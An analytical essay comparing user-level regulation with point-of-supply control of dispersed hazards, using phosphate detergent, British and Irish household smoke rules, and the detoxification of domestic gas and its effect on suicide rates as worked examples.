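# Regulating hazards held by many private users, compared with control at the point of supply

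## Many users or few suppliers: the choice and its economics

Some hazards are spread among many private users. Households burn coal and wood, farmers store pesticides, gun owners keep guns at home, and drivers run engines whose exhaust other people breathe. Owners pay for their own precautions, but other people get much of the benefit, and inspectors cannot monitor every owner. A government that wants to reduce the harm can regulate the owners or the much smaller number of firms that make, import or sell the product. Governments have tried both, sometimes on the same hazard, for household smoke, domestic gas, pesticides, firearms, vehicle exhaust, opioids and the ingredients of illegal drugs. The choice has recently come up again with open-weight AI models. Anyone may download such a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and then run or change the model.

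The basic economics are the same for all of these hazards, and phosphate detergent is a simple example. Phosphates help laundry detergent clean, but they also feed algae when the waste water reaches a lake. A government with an algae-filled lake could make it an offence for households to wash with phosphate detergent. That is a user-level rule, a legal duty on the person who holds or uses the hazard. Or it could forbid the few manufacturers and importers to sell the detergent, which is a point-of-supply control. The place where such a control applies, here the factory gate and the import dock, is its chokepoint.

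### When a user complies

Suppose a household saves *s* pounds a year by ignoring the rule and buying the cheaper phosphate brand. Let *p* be the chance that an inspector catches it in a given year, and *F* the fine. The expected penalty is *p* times *F*, and a household that cared only about money would comply only if

*pF* ≥ *s*.

People also comply out of habit, out of conscience, and because they fear the harm itself. Fear of harm gives households almost no reason to avoid phosphate detergent. If each household's phosphates do £100 of damage a year, spread evenly over the million households that share the lake, each household bears only a hundredth of a penny of the damage it causes. A loaded gun in a house with small children, by contrast, mainly endangers the owner's family. If the precaution is worth *b* to the owner, the condition becomes *pF* + *b* ≥ *s*, and a large enough *b* satisfies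 it without any inspection. The compliance rate for one hazard is therefore a poor guide to the rate for another.

Suppose 1,000,000 households would each save £60 a year by buying the cheaper brand, the fine is £300, and an inspection costs £50. The expected penalty reaches £60 only when *p* is 20%, so the authority must inspect 200,000 homes a year, at a cost of £10m. No authority inspects a fifth of all homes every year to check washing powder, and English councils, for example, rarely fine anyone even for household smoke.

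Raising the fine would reduce the number of inspections needed. At £3,000 the necessary inspection rate falls to 2% and the bill to £1m. At £30,000 the rate falls to 0.2%. In theory, ever-higher fines could keep lowering the rate, but courts are reluctant to impose ruinous fines for small offences, and many households could not pay them. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, a survey of when the law should make one party answer for another's wrongs, notes the general problem that liability gives people too little reason to take care if they lack the wealth to pay.

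Inspecting five suppliers every month at £5,000 a visit costs £300,000 a year, about a thirty-third of the bill for the households. The compliance condition is the same for a firm as for a household, but the sums are larger. If leaving the phosphate in saves a supplier £40 on each of 200,000 customers, it gains £8m a year by cheating, and a £300 fine would not deter it. It would have to face a fine above £8m or the loss of its licence. Monthly visits make detection nearly certain, and a firm with a factory has something to lose, so this approach can work even if suppliers are no more honest than their customers.

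### Comparing the two rules

Cheap enforcement doesn't settle the matter, because the two rules also prevent different amounts of harm and put different costs on people. Let *H* be the yearly harm with no rule, *N* the number of users, *c* the precaution cost per user (money, effort or lost use) and *E* the cost of enforcement. Under a user-level rule only a share *q* of users comply, so it prevents *qH* of harm and only those users pay:

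net benefit of the user-level rule = *qH* − *qNc* − *E*.

A supply rule reaches everyone, but some of the prevented harm comes back through another product, method or source. Call this displacement, and let *d* be the share that returns. Here people might drive to the next country for the old brand, or makers might switch to some other ingredient that algae also like. Then

net benefit of the supply rule = (1 − *d*)*H* − *Nc* − *E*,

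with its own *c* and *E*. In the invented country, take *H* as £100m. A household that seeks out a phosphate-free brand by itself pays £60 extra, but if every maker has to reformulate at once, the extra cost falls to £40.

| Rule | Harm prevented | Precaution cost | Enforcement | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-level, 30% comply | £30m | £18m | £0.5m | £11.5m |
| User-level, all comply | £100m | £60m | £10m | £30m |
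| Supply, 20% displaced | £80m | £40m | £0.3m | £39.7m |
| Supply, 60% displaced | £40m | £40m | £0.3m | −£0.3m |

The £0.5m in the top row pays for 10,000 inspections, which gives each user a 1% chance of a visit and an expected penalty of £3. Almost all of the 30% who comply therefore do so for reasons other than the fine. Such a rule is weak, but it is cheap and still does some good.

With these figures, the supply rule beats the fully enforced user rule only when *d* is below about 0.30, and it beats the weakly enforced one when *d* is below about 0.48. From 0.48 to just under 0.60, it still does some good, but less than the weakly enforced user rule. Above that, it does net harm. I suspect most real disputes about supply rules are about the value of *d*, even if the parties think they are about something else.

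Displacement is also the hardest of these quantities to measure. A ban will cut sales of phosphate detergent to nothing, but the drop in sales does not measure *d*. That requires measuring the total algae in the lake from every source. The value of *d* can also grow over the years as other sources become organised, and it can exceed one if people switch to something worse.

Two simplifications in the formula matter. First, it applies the cost *c* to every user, including those whose harm comes back another way. That fits a case where a household pays for the reformulated powder and the new ingredient then feeds the algae, but it fits badly where people avoid the rule altogether. If the displaced 60% also avoid the £40, the last row changes from a loss of £0.3m to a gain of £23.7m, minus whatever they spend on driving across the border. Second, the formula spreads the harm evenly across users.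 Some households may live where a treatment plant removes phosphates, and a supply rule makes them pay £40 a year for no benefit, whereas a user-level rule can exempt them.

### Gatekeepers, and how they fail

The law can also put duties on firms between the maker and the user. Some of these firms, such as retailers, are gatekeepers, meaning third parties that can prevent misuse by withholding a product or service. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, examined when the law should hold such parties liable, even though they are neither the main wrongdoers nor the main beneficiaries. Its examples ranged from accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud to employers who hire people with no right to work.

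Kraakman set four conditions, which Zittrain (2006) quotes in full in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*. The misconduct must be serious, and practicable penalties must not be enough to deter it. Private firms must not already have sufficient reason to stop it. Those firms must be able and willing to prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they could turn. Legal rules must also be able to induce the firms to detect it at reasonable cost.

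Setting aside whether green lakes are serious enough, a shop near the lake does rather well on this test. Fining households is impracticable, the shop has no reason of its own to refuse a sale, and reading a label takes almost no effort. The shop may still fail on reliability because of displacement, since a shop in the next country sells the same box. Kraakman returned to this point in 1998, arguing that gatekeeping against intentional misconduct depends in large part on how easily would-be wrongdoers can contract around the honest gatekeepers.

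Detection gets much harder when a product has both lawful and unlawful buyers, because a shop can identify the product but not the customer's purpose. Zittrain sets out Kraakman's distinction between whistleblowers, who alert the authorities, bouncers, who turn people away on simple criteria, and chaperones, who monitor and influence a client over a long relationship. A shop can act as a bouncer by checking a buyer's licence at the till, but it can hardly chaperone someone who comes in twice a year. Innocent customers also face paperwork and refusals, and the heavier the liability, the more honest buyers a cautious shop will turn away because they look doubtful.

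Gatekeepers may fail to prevent harm even when they could. In *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, the law professor Tuch lists the familiar failings of the law firms, banks and accountants that vet corporate transactions. They may care more about escaping liability than about preventing the wrong, they depend on fees from the clients they are supposed to watch, and when several work on one deal, they can leave gaps between them. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, also by Tuch, adds that such firms often depend on one another, so any one of them may be unable to stop a fraud alone. The same could happen in a supply chain, with the importer relying on the wholesaler to check and the wholesaler relying on the shop.

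Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, observes that gatekeepers usually do not benefit from the misconduct they could prevent. A retailer does benefit, because it earns a margin on every sale, including those it should refuse. In this respect it is closer to the accountants Tuch describes, who depend on fees.

It matters whether a private enforcer depends on the firm it checks or the firm depends on the enforcer. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo 2020) contrasts two arrangements that American regulators have used. In the first, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Facebook to hire an outside auditor, whom Facebook could replace if it disliked the result. In the second, regulators have required large firms to police the smaller businesses that depend on them, as when Facebook has to monitor the developers of apps on its platform. There the enforcer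 can cut off the business it is checking, and that threat can be devastating. Van Loo thinks the second arrangement is promising for regulators short of resources, but warns that a badly designed version would create a large area of unaccountable private power.

Sometimes there is no longer a central supplier to control. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, a company that distributed file-sharing software. Zittrain judged that the ruling had no practical effect on the spread of such software, because newer networks often had no central website or service to shut down. He expected the pressure to move to software authors, who might have to write programs that they could recall or modify after users had them.

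Tuch holds that, even where a gatekeeper exists, gatekeeper liability is justified only if, combined with direct liability, it deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives. Tuch considers this very hard to establish. This may be partly because the net-benefit comparison needs a value for *d*, which nobody has before the rule takes effect.

### The case for regulating individuals anyway

Since the 1970s, environmental law in the United States has, with few exceptions, regulated large industrial sources, as Vandenbergh (2004) points out in *From Smokestack to SUV*. Vandenbergh objects that individuals are now the largest remaining source of many pollutants. Each person adds a tiny amount by driving, mowing and pouring chemicals down the drain, but the total is enormous. Kuh (2012), in *When Government Intrudes*, cites estimates that individuals account for about a third of the chemicals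 that form smog, and that households send as much mercury into waste water as all large industrial facilities combined.

Vandenbergh argues that regulators could reach their goals for some of these pollutants at lower cost if they could also try to change individual behaviour, and that for others this may be the only way. Much of the harm comes from how people use a product and how much they use. A supply rule can change what is in a fertiliser, but it has much less influence on how thickly people spread it or whether they spread it just before rain.

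Vandenbergh writes that traditional commands and economic measures have limited prospects with individuals, and that providing information and managing social norms are more promising, either alone or together with the traditional measures. Commands might work better once information has changed what people believe. Used too early, they might backfire, because intrusive enforcement can weaken compliance or provoke a political backlash.

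Kuh thinks other scholars have dismissed mandates on individuals too quickly. They usually argue that enforcement would be difficult and perhaps prohibitively expensive because individuals are numerous, scattered and often out of sight. Their other usual objection is that people would not tolerate the intrusion, even if enforcement were affordable.

Kuh gives several replies on cost, and they fit into the compliance condition. New technology, such as meters that track the power use of single appliances or chips in rubbish bins, raises *p*. So does the fact that much of the conduct is visible, since a neighbour or an officer can see who drives to work alone and what goes into the bin. Local authorities already enforce local rules, and adding one more to their rounds lowers the cost of each inspection. Finally, even without rigorous enforcement, a law can shift people's sense of what is acceptable,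 which affects conscience without changing *p*.

Kuh's first three replies don't help much with detergent, because its use isn't visible from the street. The remaining reply, the effect on norms, rests on legal theorists' arguments rather than measurements of compliance. But Kuh proposes mandates only as a supplement to other tools, in some circumstances, and the 30% row in the table roughly represents a modest success.

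Kuh concludes that the intrusion objection is real for some conduct inside the home and weaker elsewhere. Direct rules on individuals also provoke resistance because people can see what the rules cost them, whereas indirect rules hide the cost. A household that has to hunt for a £60 alternative knows whom to blame, while one that pays £40 more for reformulated powder may never notice. This makes supply rules easier to pass but not better, and a government can use them to impose a cost *c* that voters would have refused had they seen it.

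### Protection that needs no action

Public-health specialists also distinguish between active and passive protection, a distinction separate from the one between users and suppliers. Active protection works only if the user does something every time, such as fastening a seat belt, boiling drinking water or locking a cupboard. Passive protection, such as an airbag or chlorine in the mains water supply, works without any action from the user.

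Active protection loses effectiveness because people have to repeat it. Someone who remembers a daily precaution 99 times in 100 still forgets it three or four times a year, and among a million such people 10,000 go without it on any given day. An inspector who finds a cupboard locked one day learns little about whether it will be locked the next. User-level rules mostly demand active protection, so *q* in the formula has to cover both the people who never comply and the lapses of those who usually do.

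Supply rules often, but not always, provide passive protection. A child-resistant cap comes from the manufacturer but works only if somebody closes it. Passive protections also differ in how well they last. When refiners took the lead out of petrol, they left drivers with nothing to remove. A built-in safeguard, one the maker puts into the product, may last only as long as the owner lets it. If it costs the owner money or reduces power or convenience, the owner again has a saving *s* from getting rid of it and weighs that against the chance of a fine, usually with no inspector nearby.

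## Household smoke: rules on burning and rules on selling fuel

Britain began regulating household smoke in 1956 with rules on what people could burn at home, while Ireland's government banned the sale of smoky coal in Dublin in 1990. Both countries now restrict both burning and sales.

Before the 1950s, British smoke laws exempted home fires. Those fires produced more than half of city smoke, according to Mosley's *Clearing the air*, a history of the change in the law. In December 1952 a smog killed some 4,000 Londoners by the official count, and probably about 12,000 by later estimates. A committee under the industrialist Hugh Beaver then recommended outlawing coal smoke from homes as well as factories in urban areas, and Parliament passed the Clean Air Act in 1956.

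### Smoke control areas

The Act let local councils declare smoke control areas, districts where chimneys may not give off smoke. A council surveyed the streets, published a boundary and a starting date, and sent the plan to the ministry for approval. Households had at least six months' notice. In the large English towns studied in *The Long-Term Human Capital and Health Impacts of a Pollution Reduction Programme* (Fukushima, von Hinke and Sørensen, 2024), the starting date came an average of 16 months after the council submitted its plan. After that date, a household whose chimney gave off smoke could be fined up to £10 per offence, roughly £200 to £300 in today's money.

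A household could comply by burning an authorised fuel, one the government accepted as smokeless. Most people chose coke or manufactured briquettes. Gas and electric heating also complied, but a 1946 official report had found that heating a room continuously with coal cost about half as much as with either.

The same system still operates, though the usual fuel is now wood, which is not authorised. People in a smoke control area may burn it only in a stove that Defra, the environment department, has approved. The occupier, whether owner or tenant, faces a penalty of £175 to £300 for a smoking chimney, according to the government's guidance to councils, *Smoke control area enforcement by local authorities in England* (2022). Buying unauthorised fuel for an unapproved stove is a separate offence with a fine of up to £1,000.

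In the 1950s and 1960s, many older homes needed new grates or heaters before they could use the new fuels. Councils repaid 70% of the cost if the household finished the work before the starting date. Central government paid 40% of the total and the council paid 30%. The Beaver committee expected a conversion to cost £10. By 1970, after the government had extended the grants to more expensive gas and electric appliances, the average cost was £70, and the household's share had risen from £3 to £21.

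Households spent much more than that share. In a report from about 1972, in the Wellcome Library's *London's Pulse*, a London health officer put the grant-aided work at about £440,000 and estimated that people had spent at least another £500,000 on heating alterations that did not qualify for grants. On those figures, public money covered about a third of the total. Some of the other spending was probably on central heating that people wanted anyway.

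The grants also got inspectors into people's homes. Officials had to visit at least twice to approve and inspect the work, and households had a reason to let them in. The rule applied to users, but many of the conversions the grants paid for, such as replacing a coal grate with a gas fire, gave passive protection. Coke grates were less secure because people could still burn coal in them.

Smoke control took much longer than the 10 to 15 years the Beaver committee had predicted. Councils were free to do nothing until a second Act in 1968 gave ministers power over those that had fallen behind, and by 1970 only twelve had finished. London was fully covered by 1980 and Greater Manchester by 1990. Mosley blames the cost to councils outside London, the staff needed for the visits, and resistance in mining towns, where miners received coal as part of their pay. Smokeless fuel also ran short, because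 coke was a by-product of making gas from coal and Britain was switching to natural gas. Some councils had to suspend their smoke control orders, and many households that had converted to coke had to convert again.

### How much the rules achieved

Smoke fell during the 1960s both inside and outside the smoke control areas declared by councils. To separate the effect of the rules from this general decline, Fukushima and colleagues collected monthly readings from about 400 monitoring stations in English towns between 1962 and 1973. They compared stations in smoke control areas, before and after each area began, with stations that were never in one.

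Fukushima and colleagues found that smoke control areas, once in operation, reduced black smoke by about 20 micrograms per cubic metre beyond the general decline, nearly a fifth of the average reading of 104. Babies conceived in an operating area were about 60 grams heavier at birth and grew up to be nearly a centimetre taller, but they did not stay in education longer.

About 8 of the 20 micrograms came before the starting date, when nobody could yet be fined but households could already claim the grant. The estimate therefore measures the combined effect of the ban, subsidy and publicity, not the effect of a ban alone.

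Sulphur dioxide did not fall detectably more inside the areas than outside them. Coke and smokeless briquettes give off about as much of it as ordinary coal, but gas gives off very little. If the rules had mainly pushed people into gas heating, sulphur dioxide should have fallen more inside the areas. It seems that in those years the rules mostly led households to replace coal with coke, and that households switched to gas at a similar pace with or without an order.

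The estimate has two weaknesses. It leaves out the first five years of the Act because the comparison towns had no monitoring stations until 1962. Councils also tended to start with slightly cleaner, better-off streets, where people might have given up coal sooner anyway. The analysis partly corrects for this by allowing each station its own trend.

Britain's National Centre for Atmospheric Science (NCAS) also attributes the cleaner air to both the Clean Air Acts and the spread of gas and electric central heating. Fouquet (2015), who studied several centuries of British fuel switching, found only a few cases in which markets even partly drove a move to cleaner fuel, and found that the laws tended to be weak and poorly enforced. Mosley notes that the air over northern mining towns began to clear only when the pits closed in the 1970s and 1980s. The rules probably sped up a decline in smoke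 that was already under way, especially where councils were willing and alternatives were affordable.

### Complaints and fines today

Only about 1% of British households now use solid fuel as their main source of heat, according to Glanville (2026), in *The rules on wood smoke were written for a different century*, an article for UK100, a network of councils. Yet burning wood and other solid fuel at home produced about a fifth of the country's fine-particle emissions in 2023, roughly as much as road transport. Most owners have a stove by choice, and the government no longer offers them conversion grants.

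The figures on enforcement come mostly from freedom-of-information requests by the campaign group Mums for Lungs.

| Period | Complaints | Fines | Prosecutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 to late 2023 | over 10,600, to councils with smoke control areas | 3 | 1 |
| September 2023 to August 2024 | over 5,600, inside smoke control areas | 4 | 0 |
| September 2024 to August 2025 | 15,195 in all, 9,274 of them inside smoke control areas | 24 | 0 |

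Reports differ on whether there has been one prosecution or none because they cover different periods. Mums for Lungs' *Wood burning* (2024), which covers the period in the first row, reports one prosecution. The group's *Local authorities still failing to tackle wood burning*, based on replies from 159 councils, found none in the following year, and *The Big Choke* (2025), also by Mums for Lungs, again found none.

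In the latest year, councils issued one fine for every 633 complaints. Even if every fine had been the £300 maximum, the average penalty would have been 47p per complaint, and many people who burn illegally are never complained about. A household that considered only the money would therefore ignore the rule.

The requests asked about "smoke from domestic fires", which councils interpreted differently. Dover District Council counted 62 complaints, of which 52 were about bonfires, two about cannabis and eight about chimneys or log burners. Smoke control rules don't apply to bonfires. Dover is only one district, but the total of 15,195 complaints is clearly not a count of illegal chimneys. The 65% rise that campaigners reported compares the 9,274 complaints inside smoke control areas with 5,600 the year before.

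Fines are also a poor measure of how much councils do. Air Quality News' *Domestic wood burning* lists Calderdale with 206 warning letters and Wolverhampton with 160, and a letter may be enough for someone who didn't know the rule. The year before, other councils did very little. According to *Councils issue just four fines for illegal wood burning* (Ames, 2024), Birmingham took no enforcement action on 783 complaints, and Manchester answered 213 with seven letters and two inspections. To judge whether the letters work, one would need to know how many recipients kept breaking the rule. A newer request, published by the Royal Borough of Windsor and Maidenhead, asks how many complaints in the year to August 2026 concerned people the council had already warned or penalised.

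### Why councils rarely prove a case

To impose a penalty, a council needs evidence that smoke came from a particular chimney at a particular time. A fire may smoke for only a few minutes after someone lights it or adds a damp log. Glanville points out that most burning happens on winter evenings, when nobody is outside to see it, and that officers are not allowed to enter a home to check the stove or the fuel.

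Once an officer has seen the smoke, the council may send a warning first. To impose a penalty, it must send a notice of intent, allow 28 days for objections, issue a final notice and, if the occupier appeals, defend the penalty before a tribunal. The council keeps the penalty, which is at most £300. Paying an officer to watch the street for two evenings and handle the correspondence probably costs more than that.

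A council seems to run little risk if it does nothing about a smoke complaint. In *Lincoln City Council (19 013 639)*, a resident complained that the council had refused to investigate a neighbour's stove in a smoke control area. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman did not take up the case because it was unlikely to find fault.

Better enforcement would not remove most of the harm either. Approved stoves still emit fine particles that an officer in the street can't see. Glanville cites research that links home burning to nearly 2,500 deaths a year in the UK. The research estimates that extending smoke control areas to every urban area would prevent 321 of these deaths, and that about 1,500 would be prevented if people burned wood only when they had no other way to heat their homes.

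### England's rules on selling fuel

The Air Quality (Domestic Solid Fuels Standards) (England) Regulations 2020 apply to sellers both inside and outside smoke control areas. Shops had to stop selling bagged house coal, the smoky bituminous kind, in May 2021, and merchants had to stop delivering it loose two years later. Firewood sold in loads of less than two cubic metres must have a moisture content of 20% or less, because wet wood gives off about twice as much smoke as dry. Sellers may supply larger loads wet but must tell the buyer how to dry the wood. Briquettes and other manufactured fuels must meet limits on smoke and sulphur.

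Rules on selling fuel suit coal much better than wood. Coal reaches homes through a small number of importers and merchants, so inspectors know where to check it. Firewood comes from farmers and tree surgeons, and people who gather fallen branches have no seller to regulate. When ministers first proposed the restrictions, The Economist's *Wood-burning stoves, the picturesque polluters* estimated that they would affect less than a fifth of logs.

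The older law on smoke control areas also requires shops to tell customers what they may burn in those areas. A shop can put up a sign by the till, but it cannot know where the logs will be burned. Under a national ban on a fuel, the seller does not need to know this, because the ban applies wherever the customer lives.

### Dublin's ban on selling smoky coal

After the oil price rises of the 1970s, many Dublin households went back to coal, and winter smoke became severe in the 1980s. The Irish government first tried a British-style smoke control area in the suburb of Ballyfermot. Then, on 1 September 1990, it banned the marketing, sale and distribution of bituminous coal throughout the city.

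The best-known study of the effects of Dublin's coal ban appeared in *The Lancet* in 2002. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Report clears the air on coal ban in Dublin* (2002), researchers from Harvard and two Dublin institutions compared the six years before the ban with the six years after it. Average black smoke concentrations fell by 70%, or about 36 micrograms per cubic metre. Deaths from causes other than injury fell by 8.0%, or by 5.7% after adjustment for weather, epidemics and death rates in the rest of Ireland. After adjustment, respiratory deaths fell by 15.5% (about 116 a year) and cardiovascular deaths by 10.3% (about 243 a year).

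Heart disease was already becoming less deadly across the rich world, thanks to better treatment and less smoking. A before-and-after comparison like this one can include part of that improvement in the ban's estimated effect, and adjusting for trends in the rest of the country may not remove it completely.

Dockery, who had worked on the original study, returned to the question in *Effect of Air Pollution Control on Mortality and Hospital Admissions in Ireland* (2013). The team examined the five years on either side of the ban, added 11 other Irish cities that had banned smoky coal later, and compared the affected counties with counties that had no ban. They also adjusted for other trends in health and social conditions.

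| Dublin, 1990 ban | 2002 study | 2013 re-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| All deaths except injuries | −5.7% | −1%, not significant |
| Cardiovascular deaths | −10.3% | no change |
| Respiratory deaths | −15.5% | −17% |

The cardiovascular effect, which had accounted for about two-thirds of the lives saved in the first study's estimate, disappeared. The respiratory effect remained in Dublin but was smaller elsewhere, at 9% for the 1995 ban in Cork and 3% for the 1998 bans.

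The re-analysis did not weaken the evidence that the bans reduced smoke. Black smoke fell by 45% to 70% in the cities with bans. These cities adopted their bans in different years, and it is hard to think of another cause that would have followed the same timetable. Dockery found no clear pattern in sulphur dioxide, much as in the English towns. Monitors pick up smoke from any fuel, including coal brought in from outside the city, so the 70% fall in Dublin already accounts for people switching to other sources of smoke within the city.

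The Dublin ban therefore cut smoke quickly, and by much more than the nearly one-fifth that English smoke control areas added to the general decline. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the Irish one compares the air before and after the ban and so includes any trend, while the English one excludes it. Dublin had also come to depend heavily on a single fuel that merchants could easily replace with smokeless coal.

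### Borders and poorer households

For years the Irish bans on selling smoky coal applied only to particular cities and towns, so people could buy it outside the boundary and bring it home. In 2012 the government also made burning it in the restricted areas illegal, to back up the sales bans. In 2020 it extended the restrictions to every town of more than 10,000 people.

A national ban took longer. Coal firms threatened to sue, arguing that the state could not ban smoky coal everywhere while peat and wet wood, which pollute about as much, stayed on sale. The rules that came into force at the end of October 2022 cover all these fuels. Solid fuel sold anywhere in Ireland must give off no more than 10 grams of smoke an hour and contain no more than 2% sulphur, and small loads of firewood must be reasonably dry.

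That moved the problem to the border with Northern Ireland, where shops may still sell smoky coal. It is cheaper there because Ireland taxes the carbon in household coal and the United Kingdom doesn't. A family in Donegal or Monaghan can drive across and buy a bootful in an afternoon. England has a milder version of the problem on its border with Scotland, where a ban on house coal was still a proposal when the Scottish Government's *Evaluation of the effects of PM2.5 due to domestic solid fuel burning* came out in July 2026.

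People who heat with coal because it is what they can afford may struggle to pay for smokeless fuel. Early smoke control was especially hard on tenants, since the landlord usually owned the fireplace and had little reason to replace it. When Dublin's ban began, the Irish government paid people on welfare in the city an extra £3 a week for fuel. In 2022 it made an exemption for rural households that burn turf (cut peat). Shops and websites may not sell turf, but people with cutting rights may still cut it, burn it and pass it on to neighbours. The exemption spares some poor households the cost of switching fuel and lets some of the smoke continue.

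### Changes in 2026

In January 2026 the British government opened a UK-wide consultation, and most of its proposals concern makers and sellers. The Independent's *Health warning to now be issued with new wood-burning stoves* reported that the smoke limit for new stoves would fall from five grams an hour to one, and that stoves and fuel would carry health labels. The maximum fine for suppliers who sell damp wood would rise from £300 to £2,000. This increase probably matters more than the labels, because £300 is a small cost to a merchant who sells by the lorryload. Ideal Home's *Have the rules around log burners changed?* gives 2027 as the expected start, but in mid-November 2026 councils were still waiting for the government's response.

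Some councils have been extending the older rules on burning. York became a single citywide smoke control area at the start of November 2026, and Cambridge will follow in April 2027, according to Ideal Home's *Will log burner owners now face £300 fines?*. Many of the old boundaries predate the housing now around them, so some households have come under the rules without knowing it.

The proposed limit would apply only to new stoves, and about 70% of the models tested since 2018 already meet it. According to the consultation documents, it is expected to cut harmful emissions from wood burning by only 10% over the next decade, because existing stoves would remain in place.

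## Domestic gas: a poison removed from the supply

Every gas cooker and fire in a house uses the same supply, so changing the gas at the gasworks affects old appliances as well as new ones.

Until the 1960s most British gas came from coal. Gasworks heated coal in closed ovens with too little air for it to burn, which produced coke and a mixture of gases, mainly hydrogen, methane and carbon monoxide. Carbon monoxide is poisonous, but it burns well, so the works had no commercial reason to remove it. According to an article in the International Atomic Energy Agency's bulletin, poisoning by unburnt gas, typically from leaks, caused nearly 90% of the deaths from this fuel. Half of all suicides in England and Wales in 1958 were also by domestic gas.

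During the 1960s the industry, state-owned since 1949, began making gas from oil, and the carbon monoxide content fell. It then moved to North Sea natural gas, which contains none. *Opportunity makes the thief. Really?* (Clarke, 2012), an essay by a criminologist who studied the episode, attributes both changes to cost savings. No law ordered the industry to remove the poison, so this was not strictly a point-of-supply control, although it worked like a very thorough one. The case is good evidence of what happens to the harm when a supplier removes a hazard, but poor evidence of whether a government could make a supplier do so at a loss.

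Householders did not have to remember any precautions, but they had to let fitters in, because natural gas needs different burners. The industry converted appliances district by district. After that, unlike a family with a coke grate, householders could not undo the protection.

### Two reviews of the evidence

Lim, Buckley and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, searched five databases for studies of national measures that made a poison harder to obtain or less toxic. They kept 62 studies from 26 countries, covering domestic gas, vehicle exhaust, medicines and pesticides. For each measure with usable data, they divided the suicide rate after the change by the rate in the year before it, so a ratio of 0.5 means the rate halved. For gases, they used the rate ten years later because conversion was slow. They calculated separate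 ratios for the restricted poison and for all other methods combined, to check for displacement to other methods.

Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, reviewed the reviews. They found 20, which together drew on 179 separate studies, and graded each one. Twelve came out as "critically low" in quality, while Lim's was moderate to high. They also measured how far the reviews relied on the same studies, so as not to count one result several times. On gas they mostly adopted Lim's figures, since Lim's review contained 25 of the 37 relevant studies. The two reviews are therefore not independent evidence about gas, though they read the same numbers differently. (They agree more closely that pesticide bans work, and Steeg's evidence on firearm restrictions is weaker.)

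### England and Wales

Gas suicides in England and Wales fell by 83% between 1962–63 and 1970–71, and all suicides by 33%, according to the table in Lim's review. The table shows gas suicides falling from 10.4 to 1.75 per 100,000 people and all suicides from 24.15 to 16.15. These rates are about twice the true ones, because the table seems to add the rate for men to the rate for women. *Suicide and Deliberate Self-Harm* (Wells, 1981), which uses the official mortality records, gives a total of 12.1 per 100,000 in 1963 and 8.0 in 1970. Halving the table's rates gives a fall from about 5.2 to 0.9 for gas and from 12.1 to 8.1 overall, and leaves the percentage falls unchanged.

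Clarke reprints the yearly counts, from which the deaths by other methods follow by subtraction.

| Year | Gas | Other methods | All suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 2,637 | 2,661 | 5,298 |
| 1963 | 2,368 | 3,346 | 5,714 |
| 1967 | 1,336 | 3,375 | 4,711 |
| 1970 | 511 | 3,429 | 3,940 |
| 1975 | 23 | 3,670 | 3,693 |

The fall was unusual for its time. Wells cites a World Health Organisation comparison of 18 European countries, in which suicide rates rose in 15 between the early 1960s and the early 1970s. England and Wales had by far the largest fall.

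Wells found no compensating rise in similar deaths recorded as accidents or open verdicts, as would be expected if coroners had simply started classifying more gas suicides as something else. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, also checked accident deaths and a change in the official classification, and still thought a simple causal explanation likely. Gas suicides had fallen in every age group and in both sexes, in step with the carbon monoxide content of the gas. Kreitman doubted that better psychiatric services or voluntary organisations could have produced this pattern.

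### Clarke and Mayhew's argument

Clarke and Pat Mayhew were researchers at the Home Office, the British interior ministry, and were mainly interested in crime. They favoured preventing it by reducing opportunities, for instance with better locks. Their critics replied that a determined offender would just go elsewhere. Suicide looked like a hard test of Clarke and Mayhew's approach, because most people assume it comes from a deep and settled motive. If removing one opportunity lowered the total number of suicides, the same should hold for thefts committed on impulse.

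Between 1963 and 1975 suicides fell from 5,714 to 3,693, and gas went from 40% of the total to almost nothing. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, inferred that access to a means helps determine whether a suicide happens at all, as well as how. Lim and colleagues suggest this may be because many attempts are impulsive and people are often discouraged when their preferred method is unavailable. The delay gives them a better chance of surviving and recovering.

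The counts give a rough upper limit on the displaced share, *d*. From 1963 to 1975, annual gas suicides fell by 2,345 and other suicides rose by 324. Even if all 324 people would otherwise have used gas, *d* was only 14%. Starting from 1958 gives 39%, because other suicides then rise by 1,009 while gas suicides fall by 2,614. But 685 of that rise came before 1963, when gas suicides had fallen by only 269. Displacement can explain at most 269 of those 685, so something else was already increasing suicides by other methods.

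The opposite change happened between the wars, when gas suicides became common in England and Wales. Thomas, Chang and Gunnell (2011), in *Suicide epidemics*, found that between 1919 and 1935 the gas rate rose by 5.1 per 100,000 while the rate for other methods fell by 2.2. If all of that fall came from people switching to gas, 43% of the increase in gas suicides replaced suicides by other methods and 57% was additional. This split is rough because the period began just after a world war and included the Depression, but it fits the later evidence that displacement was partial at most.

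### Countries where the total rose

Suicide rose in several other countries that removed carbon monoxide from their gas. In the Netherlands, the usual example, gas suicides fell from 14.0 per million in 1962 to 0.4 in 1973, but total suicides rose by 31%. In Scotland, where gas had accounted for as large a share of suicides as in England, the total fell by only 10%. An obvious explanation is that people in these countries switched methods.

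Clarke and Mayhew (1989) replied in *Crime as Opportunity* that suicide was rising in both countries anyway, and that this rise hid the benefit of the safer gas. They could not rule out displacement, and the journal's abstract says only that the fall "may have been masked".

The reply can be checked against Lim's figures. The next table gives changes per 100,000 people, with the English and Welsh rates halved. The change in other methods is the change in the total minus the change in gas.

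| Country and years | Gas | Other methods | All suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 1962–63 to 1970–71 | −4.3 | +0.3 | −4.0 |
| Scotland, 1962 to 1975 | −4.0 | +3.1 | −0.9 |
| Netherlands, 1962 to 1973 | −1.4 | +3.4 | +2.1 |
| West Germany, 1963 to 1976 | −2.2 | +4.5 | +2.3 |
| Belgium, 1968–72 to 1978–81 | −0.6 | +5.9 | +5.3 |
| Australia, 1960 to 1970 | −0.8 | +2.5 | +1.7 |
| Japan, 1969 to 1982 | −0.5 | +3.4 | +3.0 |
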